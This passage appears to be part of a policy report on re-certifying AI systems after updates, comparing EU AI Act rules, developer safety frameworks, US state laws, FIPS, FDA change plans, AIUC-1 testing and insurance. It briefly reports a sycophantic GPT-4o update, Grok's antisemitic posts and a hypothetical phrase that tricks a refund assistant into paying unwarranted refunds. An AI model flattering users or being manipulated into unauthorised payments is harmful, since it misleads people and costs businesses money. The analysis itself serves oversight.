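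Smaller changes are harder to classify. Suppose the personnel department regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but the system may become more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. The exception for continued learning fits this case poorly, because Recital 128 describes systems that adapt automatically and here the department starts each retraining itself. The retraining could still be exempt from a new assessment under the general definition if it was planned for in the initial one. Otherwise the retailer would have to measure the effect on each group to know whether the law requires a new assessment.

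The department could also change the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and the system shortlists 100 of each. The department then gives more weight to uninterrupted employment, and the system shortlists 70 women and 130 men. The code, the training data and the length of the shortlist are unchanged, but the share of female applicants shortlisted has fallen from 20% to 14%, and the share of male applicants has risen from 20% to 26%.

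The vendor clearly expected customers to change the weights, since it built the page for doing so, but it's doubtful whether this makes every setting a planned change. The retailer has a good case that its change was planned if the vendor assessed the system across the range of weights the page allows. If the vendor assessed only the default weights, it has no evidence about the results of other weights.

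In the third case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions. Of the three changes, this one is the most likely to count as substantial, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. Measurements of recent updates also give little reason to assume that a newer model is safe to swap in. For example, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy by about 20 points with one prompt and raised it with another.

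CERRE points out that whether a change requires a new assessment again depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. A vendor could write that it would "move to newer models when they become available", and in the ordinary sense it would have foreseen the swap. But it could not have assessed a model that didn't exist yet. Medical device regulators avoid this problem by approving a planned change together with the tests it must pass.

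The Act also determines who must carry out the new assessment. If the vendor's swap is a substantial modification, the vendor remains the provider and must carry out the assessment. If the retailer's new weights are a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then give the retailer the information and technical access it needs. CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so a vendor may not know that its customers are using the system in ways it never assessed.

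The rules are also unclear on whether live trials require a new assessment. Providers often send some users to an updated version and compare the results before releasing it to everyone. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A trial on live applicants could count either as research on the new version or as its release. If it counts as a release, the provider would have to finish the new assessment before gathering the evidence the trial was meant to supply. The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which requires a plan, registration and the consent of the people involved.

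### The missing guidelines

The European Commission intended to settle questions like these with guidelines on substantial modification, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists among those to be developed in 2026. As of November, neither a draft nor a final version appears to be public.

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists related guidelines in *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. In August the list included guidelines on banned practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, but these cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the resulting duties for later, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. A promised template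 for assessing effects on fundamental rights had reached only the draft stage, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the May draft treats several connected AI systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If the Commission took the same approach to modifications, a hospital with four linked systems might have to reassess all four after an update to the first.

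In the meantime, providers can borrow from other product laws. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, like those for medical software, and points to draft guidance under the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. Under that guidance, the test is whether a software update introduces a risk that the original assessment did not anticipate, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known one. The same test would be useful for the hiring system, but it would have to cover discrimination as well as security.

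### General-purpose models

Separate rules apply to the model inside the hiring system, which the Act calls a general-purpose model because companies can use it for many different tasks. It has no single intended purpose and no conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for applying the test in Article 3(23).

The Act instead requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

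A developer that has signed the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The report explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the developer must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
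- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the old tests were inaccurate, or much better methods of testing.

A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model in the EU. It must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

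These triggers cover more causes of an outdated result than Article 3(23) does, including better elicitation, which doesn't change the model. But they don't help the retailer much, because a rise in wrongful refunds from 1% to 4% is not a systemic risk, and the updated report goes to the AI Office rather than to customers.

Companies that modify another developer's model can take on some of the developer's duties. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, cited by CERRE, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use the computing power spent on the modification as an indicator, with a threshold of one third of that used for the original training.

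That threshold is very high for ordinary fine-tuning. Training takes roughly six calculations for each weight and each token of text. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights learned from 15 trillion tokens:

Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Threshold: 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculations

A company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the retailer fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens from past refund conversations, that would be one 500,000th of the amount. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should have a developer's legal duties, but it is almost no help in deciding whether the retailer should re-test, since a little fine-tuning can change a model's results on tasks that nobody meant to affect.

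### When developers re-evaluate their own models

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company could do more or less than it promises.

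Frameworks differ in what triggers a new evaluation. When Stelling and colleagues published their assessment in December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had reached four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power.

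Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the December assessment of Anthropic describes a policy that is no longer in force. The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model affects the latest analysis.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires an evaluation of every frontier model that the company plans to release, and of any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do, even if only employees will use the agent. It also requires an evaluation when the company significantly changes how customers can use an existing model, such as by letting them fine-tune it, or when a minor update turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

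Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company's first framework, from 2024, set a more specific goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

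Stelling and colleagues object to triggers that depend on the developer first noticing a jump in capability. The objection applies to Google DeepMind's rule for later versions, OpenAI's rule for minor updates and Anthropic's new rule for models released between reports. Under each rule, the developer has to recognise the gain before running the evaluation that would measure it properly. Quick automated tests can help only with the abilities they cover, so a developer whose tests cover just mathematics and programming could miss an improvement in persuasion.

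Computing power and time don't have this weakness, because a developer knows how long it has trained a model and what the date is. But a rule based on training compute doesn't cover improvements made without further training. For example, two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's rule about how customers can use a model might have covered that change, if someone at the company had judged it significant.

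Elapsed time is the only trigger that eventually leads to a new assessment after every kind of change, even changes nobody noticed. But with a report every six months, a harmful change could go unexamined for almost that long. Anthropic's current combination of triggers protects better against slow, unnoticed change than a rule based on deployment alone, but it gives the company more discretion than the old fourfold threshold did.

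Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, often without a record of what changed and why. An outsider who relies on a framework should note its date as carefully as the date of a test.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

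The law lets each large developer decide how much modification is substantial, and the developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides. The public can then check a company's decisions against its stated criteria, but a company with loose criteria can easily comply. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

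Illinois took a simpler approach in SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. A developer can't avoid an audit by arguing that its latest change was small. But at the rate OpenAI updates chat-latest, there could be eight or nine releases between two audits.

A third bill, California's SB 813, would have private certifiers, rather than developers, decide which updates need a new assessment. In the version that the state senate considered in 2025, state-approved bodies would certify AI models and applications. Each body would have to state how long its certificates last and what they cover, including technical thresholds for updates that need a new certificate. The thresholds would at least be set before the update was made. If developers could choose their certifier, however, the bodies with the most lenient thresholds might attract the most customers.

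### Who judges whether a change is large enough

The table compares the triggers. The last column lists changes in configuration or use that could alter results without triggering the rule.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The company that makes the change | Silent changes by suppliers; a series of small edits; new kinds of user |
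| EU AI Act, Article 44 | Four or five years | The calendar; a notified body can act sooner | Changes to the model, prompt or tools between renewals that nobody reports as substantial |
| EU Code of Practice | A material change in the model, its tools or its use; a serious incident; better tests; six months for the most capable models | The developer | The operator's prompt, documents and filters; ordinary errors |
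| Anthropic, February 2026 | Three to six months; a significantly more capable model | The developer | Changes to settings, serving software or filters between reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model or agent; a significant change in how customers can use a model; an unexpected gain | The developer | Small changes to prompts, filters and routing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A first release; new capabilities or a material gain | The developer | Changes that weaken safeguards without improving performance |
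| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | The developer, by its own published criteria | The operator's prompt, tools, documents and memory |
| Illinois SB 315 | One year, from 2028 | The calendar | Any change that comes and goes between audits |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | An update above a technical threshold | The certifying body | Whatever its thresholds leave out |

In most rows, the company that made the change decides whether it was large enough to matter. This is practical because the company knows what it changed and can often test it the same day. But the company also pays for the assessment and loses sales if a release is late, so it has a reason to call a change minor. By contrast, a boiler owner in Virginia has to notify an inspector before any repair, however small the owner thinks it is.

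Companies could give the decision to employees who don't answer to the team that wants to release the product. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code moves toward this by requiring developers to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. When Stelling and colleagues examined twelve developers' frameworks, many had little of this in place. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions.

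Public authorities can overrule a company, but usually only after the change is in use. A national authority can reclassify a system that its provider wrongly treated as low-risk, and a notified body can withdraw a certificate, but both must first learn about the change. An authority that isn't told about a new system prompt has the same problem as the retailer whose provider updates a filter without telling it.

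A numerical limit would leave less to judgement. CERRE suggests that the Commission support its general criteria with performance thresholds where feasible. For the hiring system, the vendor could commit to a new assessment if any update moved the share of women or men on the shortlist by more than two percentage points on a fixed set of applications. The new scoring weights in the example moved both shares by six points, so the vendor and an inspector would both conclude that a new assessment was required. The vendor would still choose the applications, and an authority would need to check that choice.

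The CERRE paper recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules, so that providers don't delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft would all benefit from this, and they are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, although the paper attributes its views to its author alone. It also proposes a safeguard that would mean more work for such companies, a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. For the hiring system, this would mean comparing the current shortlist with the original system's, as the retailer compares each new version of its refund assistant with the saved October answers.

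## Can a certificate cover a system that keeps changing?

Certifiers of other products deal with updates in four ways. They certify one fixed version, approve certain changes in advance, certify how a company manages its changes, or keep testing the product while the certificate lasts.

To see how these schemes differ, suppose the provider retires the snapshot behind the refund assistant, and the retailer switches to the successor on 1 March 2027. The assistant still fails about 30 requests in 3,000, but about 20 of the failures are now wrong payments, up from 10.

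### Certifying one fixed version

The US government validates cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data, under a standard called FIPS 140. A laboratory tests the module, and a programme led by NIST, the US standards agency, reviews the results. A validation covers one module in one defined configuration, as Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* explains, and doesn't automatically extend to a new version.

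Certifying a fixed version gives buyers a simple check, because they only have to compare the version they run with the version on the certificate. Nobody has to judge whether a change was small. Fixed versions also suit encryption because an algorithm has one correct output for each test input, so a module that passes once will pass again if its code stays the same.

The scheme's main weakness is that it can delay security fixes. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, accepts that companies may have to patch security flaws faster than anyone can re-validate the software. Its *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read data from the memory of web servers. According to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x makes cryptography compliance process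 easier*, a supplier may issue a patch within a day, but its customer must then either install it and start a validation that could take two years, or keep a validated module with a known flaw.

A two-year wait is realistic. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the government's waiting time under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, rose from 647 days one October to 728 the following May. The programme published a notice about interim validations that May, so the wait may have fallen since.

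The programme had already created a faster route for some fixes. Agreeing on it took two years of work, according to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018), and at first it covered only flaws in a public database of known vulnerabilities. Under the previous standard, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), the laboratory reran the relevant tests, NIST waived its fee, and the certificate kept its original expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the module needed the equivalent of a new validation.

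Even with a faster route, NIST advises companies to fix a known risk before seeking the expedited validation. FedRAMP generally prefers a patched module without a validation to a validated one with a known vulnerability. It calls the patched versions of a validated module an update stream. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes encryption software, began to offer update streams for its validated modules, provided the cryptographic functions stayed the same.

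FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires cloud providers to document whether each module is validated or part of an update stream. Providers could adopt the rules voluntarily from July 2026, and the grace period ends in June 2027. If an update adds a new algorithm, FedRAMP treats that algorithm as outside the update stream, because nobody has validated it.

The retailer could face the same dilemma. Suppose fraudsters discover a phrase that makes the assistant pay refunds it should refuse, and the provider adds a filter against the phrase that evening. A strict fixed-version certificate would lapse when the filter was added, even though the assistant had become safer. An exception for urgent fixes would help, but the certifier couldn't limit it by the amount of code changed, because small changes can also do harm. According to xAI, three lines of instructions were enough to set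 off Grok's antisemitic posts.

A retailer that rents its model can't freeze the provider's filters, and it can keep using a snapshot only until the provider withdraws it. The original GPT-5 snapshot will shut down in December, 491 days after its release. If a company had applied for a certificate on the day the snapshot was released and waited 728 days, the certificate would arrive almost eight months after the shutdown.

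The retailer could download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. It would then control the weights, the serving software and the filters, but it would have to find and fix security problems itself. It would also miss the improvements in newer models.

A certificate tied to one model version would lapse at the March swap unless the retailer had already tested and certified the successor. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, which would be enough if the certifier could finish in that time. A full test would probably reveal the increase in wrong payments if it counted them separately.

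### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The approved changes form a change envelope. EU law has a similar exemption for changes the provider determined in advance.

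The plan has three parts, which the retailer could adapt as follows:

| Part | What the device maker sets out | What the retailer could set out |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Moving to a later snapshot from the same provider, with the prompt and tools unchanged |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how it will release the update | A test on 3,000 recent requests, with at most 40 failures and at most 16 wrong payments |
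| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | A new model may pay too readily, so wrong payments have their own limit |

According to Aurora TIC's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA asks device makers to set rules in advance for validating future versions, rather than to validate every version in advance. Aurora TIC, which advises device makers, adds that reviewers look closely at whether the impact assessment covers changes in real-world data and effects on particular groups of patients.

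In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance together with a plan for future changes to it. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. This task is narrow, and specialists can judge whether each image is usable. The company also controlled the algorithm, so it could describe the changes it planned.

The pass marks in the retailer's plan need to allow for chance variation. If the plan allowed no more than 30 failures, the number recorded in October, an assistant that still failed exactly 1% of requests would exceed the limit about 45% of the time by chance. With a limit of 40, the same assistant would pass about 97% of the time, and one that failed 2% of requests would pass less than 1% of the time.

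The separate limit on wrong payments is a weaker check because wrong payments are rarer. The version that goes live in March makes about 20 wrong payments in every 3,000 requests, but by chance it would still stay within the limit of 16 in about 22% of tests. Testing 6,000 requests with a limit of 29 would reduce that to about 4%.

A change to a general-purpose model is much harder to describe than a change to Caption Guidance. The retailer knows the successor's name and release date but not what the provider did to the weights. Kovrr's *Change control for AI records that survive an audit* recommends a full reassessment after any change of model family, new kind of data, wider purpose or removal of human review. Most of this is sensible, but a family name is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. With one prompt, updating from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 lowered accuracy at grading search results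 by more than 10 points, even though the two share a family name.

A refund assistant's job is much easier to specify than the model inside it. The assistant pays a refund, refuses it or hands over the request, so the retailer can set pass marks for these outcomes without knowing how the model works. A certifier could do the same for this assistant or for a system that sorts invoices, but could hardly do it for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

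However, the tests can cover only failures that the plan's writers anticipated. For example, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o would have passed under a plan that relied on OpenAI's offline tests.

### Certifying how a company manages changes

A certifier can also assess how a company handles changes instead of assessing each change. IntuitionLabs' *AI model change control* gives the main argument for this approach. Suppliers replace models every few months, and a company can't realistically revalidate its whole system each time. But if it ignores the updates, the system may get worse without anyone noticing.

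If a full test takes 150 hours, a retailer whose assistant used OpenAI's chat-latest, which changed about every 41 days, would need nine tests a year, or about 1,350 hours, to cover every update. A good process would identify which updates warrant a full test.

UN Regulation 156 applies this approach to software updates for vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its software update management system. The system must record the software versions in each type of vehicle and establish whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If an update does, for example by changing how the car brakes, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. An identification number links the approved features to their software, much as a version fingerprint could link an AI test to a model.

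ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, plan changes and review how well its controls work. Certificates normally last three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

An auditor of such a system looks mainly at procedures and records. In a sample form from StartISO's *Module 5*, an unofficial course on the standard, a fictional employee proposes automating a company's bias tests. The tests would take 15 minutes instead of four to six hours and run after every code change. An auditor could confirm that the company had approved the proposal and was running the tests, but this would not show how biased the system was.

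A draft requirement from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has the same limitation. A company must document, test and approve each change of AI model before using it, and must read the release notes if the model comes from outside the company. The requirement doesn't specify which tests to run or what score the model must reach. The retailer could follow every step and knowingly approve a model that fails 4% of requests.

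Besides Regulation 156, a car must meet separate technical rules on brakes, steering and other equipment. Refund assistants have no equivalent rule that sets a maximum share of wrongful refunds. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give customers some reason to believe the retailer takes changes seriously, but it would not give them the assistant's failure rate.

A good process can also approve a bad update. An auditor might have found nothing wrong with how OpenAI followed its procedure before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because the problem was what the procedure measured and how little weight it gave to the experts' doubts.

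If the retailer had certified only its process, the March swap would not affect the certificate. An employee would learn of the swap, test the new model and sign the approval. The auditor might see that approval a year later, or might never see it if the audit sampled other changes.

### Research on certificates that change with the software

In *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena propose a certificate whose status can change when the system does. At any time, the certificate is valid, suspended, superseded or revoked. Software monitors the system for new code, newly discovered vulnerabilities and unusual behaviour, and suspends the certificate if it detects any of them. A planning step then determines the response.

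| What has changed | Response |
|---|---|
| A minor code change in a component that isn't critical | No new tests |
| Behaviour shifts because of the surroundings or a minor code change, or a major code change leaves behaviour the same | Repeat the tests of the affected components |
| Someone discovers a vulnerability, or a major code change alters the behaviour of a component that isn't critical | Add new tests and test the affected components |
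| The code or behaviour of a critical component changes, or the system gains a new component | Write a new test plan and run all of it |

If the tests succeed, a new certificate supersedes the old one. If they fail, the certifier revokes the old certificate.

The paper's example is a program that works out discounts for an online shop and must respond within 10 milliseconds. Its developers update the database to make it faster, which also changes the behaviour of the component that answers requests. Because critical components have changed, the certifier writes a new plan with a stricter limit of 7 milliseconds and runs every test again.

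Anisetti and colleagues evaluated the scheme on three systems of 36 to 41 small programs each. They compared it with an existing method that repeats some tests after minor code changes and all of them after major ones. The new scheme detected 99% of changes and identified 87% of the affected components, compared with 68% and 50% for the existing method.

The comparison gives the new scheme an advantage, because the existing method reacts only to code changes and the data also included behaviour changes that involved no new code. The researchers generated many of the changes at random instead of collecting them from real updates. The scheme recognised only 84% of the cases that called for a completely new test plan. In the other 16%, it chose a different response, which could have left an outdated certificate in force with too few tests.

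The experiments measured response times, which are much easier to monitor than whether a refund is correct. The savings also depend on a change affecting only some components. The refund assistant uses its model for every decision, so a new model would always require the full set of tests.

In *Evaluate*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that a parameter change that would matter little in ordinary software can be significant in an AI system, and it advises more thorough regression testing. For example, changing one line of the refund assistant's prompt could alter hundreds of decisions.

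Suspending the certificate after every alarm would be impractical because frequent checks produce many false alarms. The certifier would need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, or a short grace period to investigate each one.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, already relies on repeated tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. Auditors accredited by AIUC examine the agent's safeguards, while AIUC carries out the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the agent is tested at least every three months.

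The standard itself confirms that outside experts must test at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, unsafe use of tools and any further risks that the customer has defined. This requirement is in the version of 15 July 2026, which AIUC reproduced in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

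The company must list the changes that need formal approval, name a person responsible for each, and test internally before such a change goes live. Examples of such changes include choosing a model, making a material change to the main prompt, and adding or removing safeguards. myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing* lists a frequency of 12 months for this requirement, which probably refers to how often auditors check the records. None of the requirements calls for an outside test because the model has changed.

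AIUC also gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example of a change that needs approval. If the retailer measured accuracy, a 10% fall would take it from 99% to about 89%, with about 11 times as many failures. If it measured failures, a rise from 1% to 1.1% would be enough to need approval. The standard would be clearer if it required a limit on each serious kind of error.

Quarterly tests can miss short-lived faults. All three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 took effect and ended between 4 March and 20 April, so outside tests on 1 March and 1 June would have missed them. A lasting fault that started at a random time would be present for a month and a half, on average, before the next quarterly test.

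The number of cases in each test matters as much as how often the tests are run. If outside testers gave the refund assistant 200 requests each quarter, they would expect 0.7 wrong payments from the old model and 1.3 from the new one, a difference far too small to notice. They would do better to attempt forbidden payments directly. AIUC describes such a test, in which a hypothetical agent tries to make an unauthorised refund, along with limits on which tools the agent can use and how much it can spend.

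AIUC advises financial firms to do more than its own standard requires. It recommends reassessing a system after changes to the model, prompt, documents, tools, memory, hosting or customers, among other things. It prefers repeating only the affected tests if the firm can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If a change takes the system outside its approved limits, the firm should review the approval before expanding the system's use.

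In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser raises several doubts about AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

His main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. The company's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. That argument is stronger if AIUC itself would pay a large share of each claim.

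Other certifiers separate these roles more clearly. TÜV NORD's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* requires someone other than the auditors to decide whether to suspend a certificate. A similar rule for AI agents would make it easier to withdraw a certificate from a valuable customer.

### What the insurance covers after an update

Insurers seem to have published few policies written for AI, so it is hard to tell how they usually treat changes made while a policy is in force. Much depends on how the policy identifies the insured system. If it covers the assistant running the model the insurer assessed, the March swap could end the cover without the retailer noticing. If it covers the retailer's refund service whatever model it uses, the insurer takes on the risk of models that don't exist yet.

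A policy could avoid both extremes by continuing cover for a limited time after a swap if the retailer reports it and passes an agreed test. The insurer could also reserve the right to suspend cover if it finds a dangerous condition, as boiler insurers do. But a bad AI update may have no visible sign like the corroded plate a boiler inspector can see, so the insurer may first learn of it from claims.

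In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed with the company Armilla, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy is useful after a model swap only if its terms treat the new model as part of the insured system. Otherwise the insurer could argue that the insured system never got worse and that the customer replaced it with a different one.

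Model updates create a larger problem for insurers than boiler explosions did, because many customers use the same model and a provider's update can affect all of them on the same day. A boiler explosion in Denver did not damage boilers in Philadelphia, so an insurer could spread its risk by covering more boilers.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, and each has a 2% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 35 claims ($3.5 million) in a year is less than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose 600 of the retailers use the same model, and their claims arise only when the provider releases a bad update. The expected cost is still $2 million a year, but in about one year in 50 all 600 will claim at once, for a total of $60 million.

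Selling policies to more users of that model would only increase the loss. The insurer has to limit how many of its customers depend on one provider, cap the total it will pay for one update, or buy cover from other insurers. AIUC suggests that financial firms and authorities track how many businesses share a model, how much money the agents can move and how fast, and how long it takes to find and reverse a mistake. An insurer could collect the same figures from its policyholders.

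The last of these can make a large difference. If a bad update made each of the 600 retailers overpay by $2,000 a day, the losses would reach $2.4 million in two days and $54 million in a month and a half, the average wait for the next quarterly test. The insurer could therefore save a great deal by testing the shared model itself as soon as a new version appeared and warning all its customers at the same time.

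Certification can concentrate risk. If one company tests most of the insured agents in the same way, a fault that its tests miss will go unnoticed in all of those agents. AIUC acknowledges this danger and calls it "correlated false confidence".

### The same swap under each scheme

The table shows what would happen if the retailer announced the swap on 1 March and followed the rules of each scheme.

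| Scheme | Who learns of the swap | What someone tests | Whether the certificate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The certifier, when the retailer applies for the new version | The whole assistant | No, unless the certifier has already approved the successor |
| Changes approved in advance | The retailer; the certifier through the plan's records | Whatever the plan requires, here 3,000 recent requests | Yes, if the new version meets every limit |
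| Certified process | The retailer's approver; perhaps an auditor later | Whatever the retailer's own procedure requires | Yes, as long as the retailer followed the procedure |
| AIUC-1 | The retailer's approver; outside testers at the next quarterly test | Internal tests before the swap, outside tests within three months | Yes, at least until the next outside test |

Insurance cover would depend on the certificate only if the policy's terms linked the two. A retailer could hold a valid AIUC-1 certificate and still lose its cover after a model update because the policy named the old model. It could also keep its cover after a fixed-version certificate had lapsed.

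The schemes work much less well if the provider swaps the model without telling anyone. A fixed-version certificate would stay on the retailer's website even though the retailer was now using a different version. The approved plan would not be used, and the retailer would not know there was a change to review. Only continuous monitoring or the next round of tests could reveal the swap, and 200 requests a quarter would probably be too few to do so.

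### Combining the schemes

Existing schemes already combine approaches. FedRAMP accepts patches to a validated module but not new algorithms, so it starts from a fixed version and allows a narrow range of changes. Vehicle regulators certify the manufacturer's process and also approve the vehicle. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, because the first covers the organisation and the second covers the agent.

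For the refund assistant, I would start by separating the model from the software that moves the money. A small payment program could enforce a maximum refund, allow only one refund per order and pay only the account that made the purchase. Compliance with these rules can be checked exactly, so a fixed-version certificate would suit the program, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The certificate would remain valid after the March model swap, because no model could make the program break its rules.

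The payment program can't check whether a customer deserves a refund, so the model needs a different kind of certificate. A change envelope could allow new snapshots that stay within fixed limits on wrong payments and wrong refusals. The certifier would keep some of the test requests secret and replace them regularly, so that the retailer couldn't tune its prompt to pass. The certifier would also run its own test soon after each swap instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

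The process audit would then have a narrower purpose than under ISO/IEC 42001 alone. The auditor would check that the retailer had reported every change and had not released a version that failed. This check matters because the other parts depend on it, and a retailer that hid one swap could keep its certificate for months.

Suspension is easier to enforce if the service can continue safely without the certificate. The retailer could have employees approve payments until the assistant passed again, which would be slow but would still let customers get refunds. Some systems have no such simple fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that stopping a robot at once can be dangerous if it is balancing or carrying a load. The survey also holds that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed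 valid after a material change, so the certifier of such a robot would have to agree on a safe reduced mode before issuing the certificate.

This combination would cost more than any one scheme, and a small retailer might not be able to afford it. To share some of the work, a certifier could test a new snapshot once on common refund requests and give the results to every retailer that used it. Each retailer would then test only its own prompt, policy and tools. Many retailers would also get the shared results before their customers used the new snapshot, but a problem the shared test missed could go unnoticed at all of them.
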